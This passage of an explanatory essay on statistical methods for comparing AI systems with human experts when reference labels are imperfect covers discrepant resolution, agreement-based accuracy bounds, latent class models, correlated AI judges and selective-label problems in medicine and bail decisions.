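| Support devices | 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
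| Support devices | All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% |

For an enlarged heart, the gap in F1 grows from 0.02 overall to 0.35 on the unanimous images, but only 6 of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart. Judging by the scores, Gemini 3 caught four of the six and raised 13 false alarms, which is enough to lower F1 sharply when there are so few real cases. The accuracy gap on the unanimous images was 7 points, the same as on the 4–1 images and almost the same as overall.

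The evidence is stronger for support devices. On the 345 images where experts were unanimous, 158 of which showed a device, the model scored 0.22 lower than people in F1 and 26 points lower in accuracy. On the 50 most disputed images, it scored slightly higher in F1 and only 5 points lower in accuracy. A test using only disputed images would have hidden a serious weakness in the model.

The pattern does not always hold. For a widened outline of the heart and central chest, Gemini 3 missed most of the real cases at every level of agreement, so it trailed by about 0.46 in F1 throughout. The accuracy gap still grew from 10 points on the most disputed images to 31 on the unanimous ones.

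Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting results by level of agreement whenever scores fall below about 80%, and giving the number of images and the share of real cases at each level. This is good advice, but a panel of five readers can measure agreement only roughly. If 80% of all radiologists would report a finding, a panel of five would still split 3–2, one way or the other, about a quarter of the time. Unanimous images also tend to be easy, and a hospital needs to know how the AI does on difficult scans too. The report should therefore include the overall result alongside the results for each level of agreement.

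### What goes wrong when only disagreements get a second look

If an expert judges who was right only in the cases where an AI and the reference disagree, the AI's corrected score will usually be too high.

Suppose a panel and an AI each get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and 40 of those mistakes are the same. They disagree on 120 cases, 60 where the AI is wrong and 60 where the panel is, so the AI scores 88% against the panel's answers. A flawless expert then re-examines the 120 disagreements and corrects the panel's 60 mistakes. The AI's score rises to 94%, though its true accuracy is 90%. The extra four points come from the 40 shared mistakes, which still count as correct because nobody re-examined them.

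This kind of review can raise the AI's score but never lower it. An expert who decided each of the 120 disagreements by coin toss would also raise the score to about 94%.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this practice discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates, and FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives a worked example of the problem. Some studies still do it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive samples improved to 95.3% after researchers investigated 62 results on which a new test and its comparison methods differed. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex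 PCR Respiratory Panel*, by contrast, researchers sent disagreements to a laboratory whose staff did not know the original results, and left their main figures unchanged.

The unchecked part can be large. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, reviewers looked only at failures on four of the question sets, examining 250 questions and leaving 252 passed questions unchecked. They attributed 95% of those failures to faulty questions, answer keys or grading. The reviewers could also see a preliminary review written by an AI. When two reviewers judged the same question, they disagreed on 56 of 196 questions.

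An evaluator can correct this by also re-examining a random sample of the agreements. In the invented example, the evaluator could mix 220 of the 880 agreements with the 120 disagreements and send all 340 cases to the expert. About 10 of the 220 would be shared mistakes, which suggests about 40 among all 880 and brings the AI's estimated accuracy back to 90%. With a sample of that size, the 95% interval would run from about 87% to 92%.

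The expert should not know which cases are disagreements or which answer came from the AI. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of what AI-written clinical notes leave out, a clinician graded the importance of facts without seeing a machine's grades. The clinician then reviewed 15 disagreements with the machine's grades and reasoning visible, and changed five grades to match the machine's. The clinician may have noticed something in the reasoning that they had missed, or may have deferred to the machine. An evaluator can keep the blind verdict as the main result and report the later one separately.

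Shared mistakes matter less when there are many ways to be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The experts who contributed the problems also supplied the answers, mostly numbers that are hard to guess. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers took these back to the experts, subtle errors turned up in the experts' own solutions, and the AI had been right in each case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

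Chandra and colleagues do not report a similar check of the answers that matched from the start. Two people who both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, but if the answer is a long decimal number, they will rarely match unless they made the same mistake in the calculation. The score of 98% is therefore probably close to the truth. There is still some risk, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems and could have picked up an error that the tested system would also make. A physicist could check for this by reworking a random sample of the matching answers without AI.

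## Comparing accuracy when no reference answer can be trusted

Re-examining a sample of cases helps only if the second judgment is more reliable than the first, and for some questions no more reliable judgment is available. No laboratory test shows whether a film review is positive or a lesson was well taught, and another expert may make the same mistakes as the panel. The evaluator then knows only who agreed with whom. That can be enough to rank an AI against people, but only if the evaluator makes assumptions about how their mistakes overlap.

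### A ceiling for people and a floor for the AI

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) calculates an upper bound on the average accuracy of a group of people from how often they agree with each other. It also calculates a lower bound on the AI's accuracy from how often the AI matches the group's pooled answer, such as a majority vote. If the AI's lower bound is above the group's upper bound, the AI is more accurate than the average member of the group.

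To derive the ceiling, take two people who are right on shares *p* and *q* of the cases.

1. Whenever both are right, they give the same answer. They therefore agree at least as often as they are both right.
2. Assume that each person is at least as likely as usual to be right on the cases that the other gets right. Then both are right on at least *p* × *q* of the cases.
3. Their agreement is therefore at least *p* × *q*. If they are equally accurate, it is at least *p*², so *p* is at most the square root of their agreement.

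For a group of *K* people, Xu and colleagues average over all pairs. Squaring the group's average accuracy also produces a term for each person paired with themselves, and they set the agreement in those pairs to 1. If *a* is the mean agreement between different people, then

average human accuracy ≤ √[(1 + (*K* − 1)*a*) / *K*]

This is the strict ceiling. In a large group, self-pairs are a tiny share of all pairs, so the ceiling approaches √*a*, which Xu and colleagues use as an approximation. In a small group, √*a* can be slightly too low. If two people are always right and a third is right 60% of the time, their average accuracy is 86.7%, but √*a* is only 85.6%.

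The assumption about people is usually reasonable, because easy cases are easy for everyone. It can fail if people specialise, so that one radiologist is right about fractures and another about tumours.

The floor under the AI's accuracy also takes three steps.

1. On cases where the pooled answer is right, the AI matches it only by being right.
2. On cases where the pooled answer is wrong, the AI matches it only by giving the same wrong answer. Assume that on these cases the AI gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the wrong one.
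3. The AI's matches, including the wrong ones, then can't outnumber its right answers. Its accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the pooled answer.

On yes-or-no questions, the assumption about the AI means it shares at most half of the panel's mistakes. By the formula for scored errors given earlier, marking against the panel does not understate the AI's errors exactly when this condition holds. In the conference version of the paper, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) call the assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it.

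### A worked example

Suppose people agree with each other on 80% of cases, and an AI matches their majority vote on 92%. The approximate human ceiling is √0.80, or 89.4%, so the AI passes. With three annotators, the strict ceiling is √[(1 + 2 × 0.80) / 3], or 93.1%, so the AI fails. With five annotators and the same level of agreement, the strict ceiling falls to 91.7%, so the AI passes.

A simpler argument gets around the choice between the two ceilings. When two people give different answers, at most one of them is right. If they agree on 80% of cases, their average accuracy is therefore at most 80% plus half of the remaining 20%, or 90%. The same holds for the average of a whole group:

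average human accuracy ≤ (1 + *a*) / 2

This ceiling is valid however people's mistakes overlap, as long as each case has a single right answer. With three annotators, it is lower than the strict ceiling unless they agree on every case. The AI in the example passes if its floor of 92% is sound.

Chance also matters, because the evaluator sees only a sample of cases. Xu and colleagues account for it with Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that an average over *N* independent cases differs from its long-run value by more than *t* in a given direction is at most exp(−2*Nt*²). The evaluator adds one margin to the mean human agreement and subtracts another from the AI's floor, choosing the margins so that the two bounds meet. The confidence that the AI is ahead is then at least 1 minus the sum of the chances that each bound is wrong.

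With a large group of annotators, both of Xu and colleagues' ceilings are close to 0.894, and each allowance can be about 0.016. With 10,000 cases, each error chance is about 0.5%, so the two together leave about 99% confidence. With 1,000 cases, each is about 58%. Their sum exceeds 100%, so this split of the margin gives no positive confidence, and neither does any other. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it must hold for any pattern of answers. For 920 matches in 1,000 cases, an ordinary 95% interval is about 90.3% to 93.7%, so an evaluator willing to use standard approximations could use fewer than 10,000 cases.

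Xu and colleagues applied their test to three tasks from published language datasets. In two, people had rated the sentiment of film-review text on a two-way or five-way scale. In the third, they had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table also gives the simpler ceiling, calculated from the same agreement figures.

| Task | People per case | Approximate ceiling | Simpler ceiling | Strict ceiling | Best AI's agreement with pooled answer |
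|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 3 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Sentence pairs, three classes | 5 | 0.879 | 0.886 | 0.904 | 0.919 |
| Sentiment, five classes | 3 | 0.660 | 0.718 | 0.790 | 0.591 |

For the best AI on sentence pairs, with 10,000 test cases, the reported confidence was 99.99% using the approximate ceiling. The same calculation with the strict ceiling gives only about 70%. On two-class sentiment, with 1,821 cases, the best AI reached 62% confidence even with the approximate ceiling.

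Failing the test does not mean the AI is worse than people. On the five-class task, two people agreed only about 44% of the time, so the pooled answers were probably often wrong, and even a very accurate AI would often disagree with them.

### When the AI copies the panel's mistakes

The weak point is the assumption about the AI, which may have learned the panel's mistakes from its training labels.

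Suppose three people judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases. They are unanimous on 700 and split 2–1 on 300, which makes their pairwise agreement 80%. Unknown to anyone, the majority is wrong on 20 of the unanimous cases and 60 of the split ones. The three people average 140 mistakes each, so their average accuracy is 86%.

An AI that learned from similar panels repeats all 80 of the majority's mistakes and makes 80 others. It matches the majority on 920 cases, which exceeds both the approximate ceiling and the simpler one. But it is wrong on 160 cases, so its true accuracy is 84%, and an evaluator who trusted the test would replace the people with a less accurate AI.

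The AI could copy some of the majority's mistakes and still beat the average person. For example, if it still matched the majority on 920 cases but repeated only 60 of the majority's 80 mistakes, it would be right 88% of the time. However, the claim that it is right at least 92% of the time would be false. Without an assumption about copying, a 92% match proves only that the AI's accuracy is within eight percentage points of the majority's.

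Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two simple tasks, naming the most common colour or the most common shape in an image, with 100 images for each task. Ten online workers labelled each image, and the researchers knew the correct answers from how the images were made. On the colour task, a worker was right 83.6% of the time on average, and 85.0% of the time when another worker was right. On the shape task, when the workers' pooled answer was wrong, the stronger of two AI models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%.

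Both assumptions held, but the AI models had learned from separate computer-generated images, so they had little chance to pick up the workers' mistakes. The language models in the table learned from human labels, so the check is little evidence that the assumptions hold for them.

If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, its score against the panel is still a floor on its real accuracy, though it may be far too low. *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes a simulation with 100 documents in which an AI found 81% of the relevant ones. The same AI appeared to find only 63% when it was scored against a reference produced by two imperfect people and a third who settled their disagreements.

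Xu and colleagues advise evaluators to get trustworthy answers for some cases where they can. The sample has to be fairly large and include cases on which the AI and the panel agree. If the panel is wrong on 8% of cases, a random sample of 500 would contain about 40 of its mistakes. If the AI repeated 12 of those, the 95% interval for the share of panel mistakes it repeats would be roughly 18% to 45%, which is below half. An evaluator with 500 trustworthy answers should also use them to score the AI and the people directly.

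### Latent class models

A *latent class model* estimates more than the Xu bounds do. It treats the true status of each case as hidden and uses the pattern of the judges' answers to estimate the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The AI can be one of the judges, so the comparison doesn't assume that the people's answers are correct.

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the best-known version for multiple raters in 1979. As *AGORA* (2026) describes it, each rater has a table of how likely it is to give each answer for each true class. The analyst looks for the tables and class frequencies that make the observed answers most likely.

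For yes-or-no answers, let π be the prevalence. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give the general formula. With three judges, the chance that all of them say yes is

π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃)

Se and Sp are each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The first part covers real cases that all three judges catch, and the second covers healthy cases that all three wrongly flag. Multiplying the chances assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that among cases with the same true status, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

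Each possible pattern of answers gives a similar equation. The analyst needs at least as many separate observed proportions as unknowns:

| Design | Unknowns | Separate proportions observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Three judges, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges, one population | 9 | 15 |
| Two judges, two populations | 6 | 6 |

The last row is the design that Hui and Walter published in 1980. It requires the disease to be more common in one population than in the other, and each judge to be equally accurate in both. The second condition is doubtful if one population comes from a specialist hospital, where the disease may be more advanced and easier to see.

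In the simplest case, three judges are equally accurate on real and healthy cases, and their mistakes are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 80% of the time, their accuracy *p* satisfies *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.80. The solutions are 88.7% and 11.3%, and the analyst has to assume that the judges do better than chance to choose 88.7%. The people in the invented panel also agreed 80% of the time, but their true accuracy was 86% because they shared some mistakes.

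### How correlated errors mislead the estimates

Suppose two AI systems trained on the same labels always give identical answers and are right 80% of the time. A doctor is right 90% of the time, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Half of the patients are ill, and the doctor and the AIs are each as accurate on ill patients as on healthy ones. The doctor agrees with each AI on 74% of cases, either because both are right (72%) or because both are wrong (2%).

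A latent class model that assumes the judges' errors are independent fits these data perfectly by treating both AIs as flawless and the doctor as right only 74% of the time, so it ranks the best judge last. The analyst couldn't detect this mistake from the fit, because with three judges the model estimates as many parameters as there are independent proportions in the data, which leaves none to test the assumption.

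Independence often fails in less extreme ways. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests may measure the same substance, or may all work better when disease is severe. Similarly, the same cases can be hard for both people and AI. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people, and with each other, mostly on texts that people also disagreed about.

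More data do not solve this. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated studies based on real data on tests for HIV, childhood tuberculosis and visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. In the tuberculosis and leishmaniasis simulations, increasing the number of patients from 2,000 to 5,000 barely changed the bias of the independence model. Allowing for the right links between tests reduced the bias, but in two of the tuberculosis simulations with 2,000 patients, the estimated sensitivity of bacterial culture was still 11 to 13 percentage points too high on average.

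Poor fit is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure how biased the estimates are. In the HIV simulations the independence model fitted badly and still gave unbiased estimates. Okkaoglu and colleagues also warn that the usual checks of fit can't reliably identify which tests are linked. The analyst should decide that beforehand, based on how the tests work or, for AI systems, what data each one learned from.

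Adding terms for the links also adds unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe note in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (2021) that the data may then contain too little information for a unique answer. With three judges, the model already has as many unknowns as there are proportions to estimate them from, so adding even one term leaves no unique answer.

The method also assumes distinct classes. *AGORA* shows that if the underlying quality varies continuously, as disease severity does, the Dawid–Skene estimates converge on the class model closest to the data rather than the truth, and adding more cases does not correct this.

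Even so, a flawed latent class model can be better than the usual alternative of treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, the model gave much better results even when it wrongly assumed that the tests' errors were independent. But those simulations concerned medical tests, and an AI that learned from the people it is compared with may share far more mistakes with them than medical tests share with each other.

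Without any limit on how errors overlap, the answers alone can't be used to work out how common the real cases are. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* for panels of language models that label text. The same answers fit any prevalence from 0% to 100%, since they might be unrelated to the truth. Outside evidence narrows the range. Suppose an AI flags 30% of cases, and a separate study with firm diagnoses has shown that it catches at least 80% of real cases and clears at least 90% of healthy ones. If those rates also hold for the new cases, their formula puts the prevalence between about 22% and 37.5%.

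### Why more AI judges add little

An evaluator who is short of experts may want to use several language models as extra judges. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test, although independent judges would have done this on fewer than one. Some of the 51 may have had wrong labels. But about half of these errors were mistaken answers of "contradiction", which suggests a shared bias. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

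Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

Checking such judges against outside labels fails if the people who made the labels share the judges' biases. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure that overlap. The method splits each score into the true quality, an error common to all the judges, and an error specific to the individual judge. With at least two judges and two outside sets of labels, it can calculate how far each set shares the common error.

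The method worked in simulations, but both real panels he tried, one of people and one of AI models, failed his preliminary check that the method applies. Even with unlimited data, the method also can't distinguish true quality from a bias that affects every judge and every set of labels equally.

### Comparing disagreement with disagreement

The discrepancy ratio compares the AI's disagreement with human annotators to the annotators' disagreement with each other, without estimating the true answer. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues presented it in *Discrepancy Ratio* at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020. In a simple version, the evaluator divides the first disagreement by the second, and a result below 1 means that the AI disagrees with people less than they disagree among themselves. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a related ratio based on agreement, so a result above 1 means that the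 AI does better than the average annotator.

Such results are possible because the rate at which people agree with each other doesn't limit how well an AI can perform. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed in simulations that a model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, especially when the annotators are unreliable. This can happen because a model can average out the quirks of the individuals it learned from.

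On two medical imaging tasks, Daks and colleagues concluded that their models far exceeded average human performance and beat the best experts in their datasets. The ratio alone can't support that claim. In the invented panel of three, people disagree with each other on 20% of cases. A perfect AI would disagree with the average person on 14%, giving a ratio of 0.70. An AI that always copied the majority vote would disagree with the average person on only 10%, giving a ratio of 0.50, even though it would be wrong on 80 cases.

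The AI that was less accurate than the people, with a true accuracy of 84%, would score between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on which questions it got wrong. The evaluator would again wrongly judge it better than the average person. A low ratio shows that an AI is a good substitute for the panel, which may be enough if the organisation only wants more consistent answers of the same quality.

Ratings of school lessons show how such comparisons can go wrong. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) compared experts' ratings of classroom teaching with ratings from GPT models and from encoders, which are language models that classify text rather than write it. The experts' ratings had very low reliability. By standard measures, the encoders did extremely well on every rating task and even appeared "super-human".

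Hardy then used methods that account for unreliable labels, and found that models were relying on spurious correlations and that both the models and the people had racial biases. He estimated that adding GPT ratings to a process that still involved people would have made the final ratings worse. On some tasks, though, encoders could have cut the cost of human rating by 80% and reduced bias. An organisation should therefore decide task by task whether to use a model, and test for bias separately from agreement.

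### Assumptions and warning signs

| Method | What it assumes | Sign that the assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling from the square root of agreement | People tend to be right on the same cases; the approximate version also needs them to be about equally accurate | People specialise in different kinds of case, or one person agrees with the others far less often |
| Human ceiling of (1 + *a*) / 2 | Each case has one right answer | After discussion, experts still consider two answers defensible |
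| AI floor from agreement with the pooled answer | Where the panel is wrong, the AI is right at least as often as it repeats the mistake | In a random sample with trustworthy answers, the AI repeats most of the panel's mistakes |
| Latent class model with three or more judges | Judges make independent mistakes on cases with the same true status | Judges learned from the same labels, or, with four or more judges, the model fits badly |
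| Latent class model with two judges and two populations | Mistakes are independent, and each judge is equally accurate in both populations | Disease is more advanced in one population, or estimates change when another population replaces one of the two |
| Prevalence range from outside evidence | The AI is at least as accurate on the new cases as the separate study showed | The new cases differ in severity, equipment or type of patient |
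| Discrepancy ratio | Judges who disagree less with people are more accurate | On cases with firm answers, the ratio ranks judges differently from their true accuracy |

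## Correcting for outcomes that are seen only in some cases

In much of medicine and law, the decision an AI would take over also determines which outcomes people can observe. A doctor sees biopsy results only for the patients they refer, and a judge sees who reoffends before trial only among the people they release. These outcomes are called *selective labels*. The outcome of an air strike is similarly unknown if nobody investigates it.

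Missing outcomes affect what an AI learns as well as how it scores. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on records with these gaps estimates how likely an outcome is for people a human had already selected, rather than for everyone who comes in.

### An AI that flags patients the doctors did not refer

Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients, refer 200 for a biopsy and find 60 cancers. An AI reads the same 1,000 records and flags 150 patients, including 40 whom the doctors did not refer.

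| | Doctors referred | Cancers found | Doctors did not refer | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 110 | 50 | 40 | unknown |
| AI did not flag | 90 | 10 | 760 | unknown |

If none of the 40 patients has cancer, the AI caught 50 cancers, ten fewer than the doctors. If all of them do, it caught 90, so the data can't show whether the AI or the doctors catch more cancers. Scoring only the 200 patients with biopsies would be misleading, because every recorded cancer is in a patient the doctors referred, which would give them a sensitivity of 100%.

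The data show that the AI raised fewer false alarms than the doctors, between 60 and 100 compared with 140. In the worst case for the AI, it misses ten more cancers than the doctors and raises 40 fewer false alarms, so it is still the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is less than four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital that thinks a missed cancer is worse than that would need to find out what happened in the 40 cases whose outcomes are unknown.

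Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use similar reasoning to look for better algorithms. They weight misses and false alarms equally, and count an algorithm as fairer if it selects more similar shares of two groups. They can sometimes construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

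But bounds without assumptions are usually wide. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the range for a proportion is as wide as the share of cases with missing outcomes. In the example, 800 of the 1,000 outcomes are missing, so anywhere from 6% to 86% of the patients could have cancer.

### Statistical correction and its assumption

Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. If only patients with a positive test get the definitive test, the first test's misses stay hidden and its sensitivity looks too high. Its specificity looks too low, because the healthy people it cleared are missing from the count (*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes both effects). *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

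The usual correction assumes that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among patients with the same records, those who had the definitive test are as likely to be ill as those who did not. Suppose the records show only whether the AI flagged the patient. Of the flagged patients with biopsies, 45% had cancer, so the correction adds 18 cancers among the 40 without biopsies. Of the unflagged patients with biopsies, 11% had cancer, so it adds 84 among the 760 without biopsies. The corrected sensitivity is 42% for the AI and 37% for the doctors.

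The AI now seems to be ahead, but only because the correction assumes that the doctors' suspicions were no help in telling who had cancer. This assumption implies that the doctors failed to refer 103 people with cancer. Adding age, symptoms and blood tests to the calculation would make the assumption more believable, but an analyst can't adjust for something a doctor noticed and never wrote down.

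The correction is also unstable when few misses are recorded, because each one stands for many patients who had no definitive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) varied the number of observed misses from zero to four in a simulation, and the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, close to guessing, to 0.852. Newer methods, such as those in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling for binary diagnostic tests* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), aim for more precise estimates but still assume that outcomes are missing at random.

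Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that a model can do well among tested patients and worse than chance among untested ones. They trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients who later had cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. The models had to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterised patients, their AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then checked whether the models' scores predicted major heart events within 30 days among patients who were not catheterised. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

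Their explanation is that doctors rarely catheterise someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model learns to treat it as a sign of higher risk. A model trained to detect fully or almost fully blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, still had an AUC of 0.709 among untested patients. The AUC of a model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show, fell to 0.310. People also have heart events for reasons unrelated to a missed diagnosis, but this is unlikely to explain why the angina model did worse than chance, because the blocked-artery model did well against the same outcome.

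In simulations, Schubert and colleagues gave more weight to tested patients who resembled untested ones. This failed when they judged resemblance only by the model's inputs, but worked when they used patients' true chances of being tested, which also depended on information missing from those inputs. In practice, hospitals seldom know those chances.

### Limiting the hidden information, or collecting it

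An evaluator who doubts that outcomes are missing at random can instead assume a limit on how far the missing outcomes differ from the observed ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops a general method for this. In the cancer example, suppose the cancer rate among the 40 patients is between a quarter and three-quarters of the 45% rate among flagged patients with biopsies. The AI then catches between about 55 and 64 cancers. That range includes the doctors' 60, so it's still unclear whether the AI catches more than they do.

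It is often more useful to calculate how large the difference would have to be to change the conclusion, which Rambachan and colleagues call the *breakdown* level. The AI and the doctors tie if 10 of the 40 have cancer. That is a rate of 25%, which is 55% of the rate among flagged patients with biopsies. Doctors who know why they didn't refer such patients can then say whether a rate that high is plausible. Similarly, a standard analysis of loan applications at an Australian bank suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and Rambachan and colleagues calculated how much hidden information would make that difference disappear.

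The hospital could also test the 40. If more than ten have cancer, the AI catches more cancers than the doctors. The 760 patients whom neither picked out can't affect that ranking, because both missed any cancer among them. To estimate how many cancers each side misses in total, the hospital needs to test a random sample of the 760. If it tested 100 of them and found two cancers, the estimate for the whole group would be about 15, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 54.

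This remedy needs the weakest assumptions. The hospital must pick people at random, they must turn up, and the test must be as good as the one the other patients had. The last assumption often fails because doctors are reluctant to do invasive tests on people who seem healthy. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had an angiogram, the reference test. The researchers assumed the other 74 had no clot because no sign of one appeared during follow-up. If a clot had dissolved unnoticed, the scan that missed it would have been counted as correct.

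### Lenient judges, strict judges and the bail study

A court can't release a random sample of the defendants it considers dangerous. But many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. A lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes for people a strict judge might have jailed.

Suppose lenient and strict judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 135 fail to appear in court. The strict judges release 800, of whom 100 fail to appear. An evaluator asks an algorithm to choose 100 of the lenient judges' 900 to jail. If 50 of those 100 were among the 135 who failed to appear, 85 failures remain among the other 800, compared with 100 among the strict judges' 800. The evaluator knows every outcome in this comparison because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released.

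The comparison assumes that the two groups of defendants are alike. It also assumes that the lenient judges were no better than the strict ones at choosing the first 100 people to jail. If the lenient judges were better, the algorithm gets credit for their skill. The comparison also can't test what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made comparisons of this kind using New York City arrest records. They trained an algorithm on the outcomes of released defendants and used it to rank people by risk. In one simulation, letting the algorithm decide cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the main results, "crime" meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law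 told judges to consider. They also reported reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

The comparison of lenient and strict judges cannot produce those headline figures on its own, because the algorithm would free some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers estimated their outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which again assumes that the outcomes are missing at random. If judges jailed some of them for good reasons that were not recorded in the file, the true gain is smaller. The comparison that needs no estimated outcomes also favoured the algorithm, so I would not attribute the whole result to this problem, but I trust the exact percentages less than the finding that the algorithm did better.

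Another objection is that judges may have aims the algorithm ignores. A judge may care more about a violent offence than a missed court date, or may be trying to avoid racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities together. Their figures are for an algorithm that makes every decision, but in practice judges usually see a score and can override it.

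Many other studies that compare judges assume that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter judge would release, an assumption set out in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024). It fails if judges differ in skill or in what they look for. *When Should We (Not) Interpret Linear IV Estimands as LATE?* (2020) tested a strong form of it on bail decisions by eight Philadelphia judges and clearly rejected it. Those judges' detention rates ranged only from 39.5% to 43.2%, so comparing them would reveal little about defendants whom nearly all of them detain. The same problem arises in medicine, where *Leniency Designs* (2025) cites a finding that skill accounts for about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency.

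Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoid that assumption. They measure how misconduct among released defendants changes from strict judges to lenient ones, then extend the trend to estimate misconduct if judges released everyone below a given risk score. In a large mid-Atlantic city where judges already saw an algorithm's advice, overriding it raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Extending a trend to people whom no judge released is risky, but the results were similar when they stopped at the most lenient judge and used bounds for the rest.

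*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score for about half of the defendants, chosen at random. Random selection meant that both groups contained about the same share of people who would have behaved well if released without cash bail. If the share of defendants correctly released was 2 percentage points lower when the judge saw the score, the share wrongly required to post cash bail must have been 2 points higher. The researchers could therefore measure how the score changed the judge's errors without knowing the total number of errors in either group. They found no significant improvement.

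They could only put bounds on how the score would have done alone, but the bounds were narrow enough to show that it would have recommended cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge imposed it unnecessarily. In the cases that the judge decided without the score, the score recommended cash bail in 36.5% and the judge imposed it in 25.2%. A harsher rule will usually produce more false alarms even if it ranks defendants well, so this result is consistent with the other two studies. Kleinberg, Angelova and their colleagues compared judges and algorithms at equal release rates, which tests the ranking, while the Wisconsin study tested the score with the cut-off that the county used. An organisation needs both results, because it can change a bad cut-off much more easily than a bad ranking.

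### Warnings that change the outcome

Even a recorded outcome can mislead if someone acted on the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient is likely to return to hospital. The patient gets extra care because of the prediction and stays well, so the prediction looks like a false alarm in the record.

Suppose an AI flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 40 of the flagged patients would return, along with 20 of the other 900. Nurses follow up with all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 returns.

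| | Without follow-up | With follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who return | 40 | 10 |
| Other patients who return | 20 | 20 |
| Share of flags that look correct | 40% | 10% |
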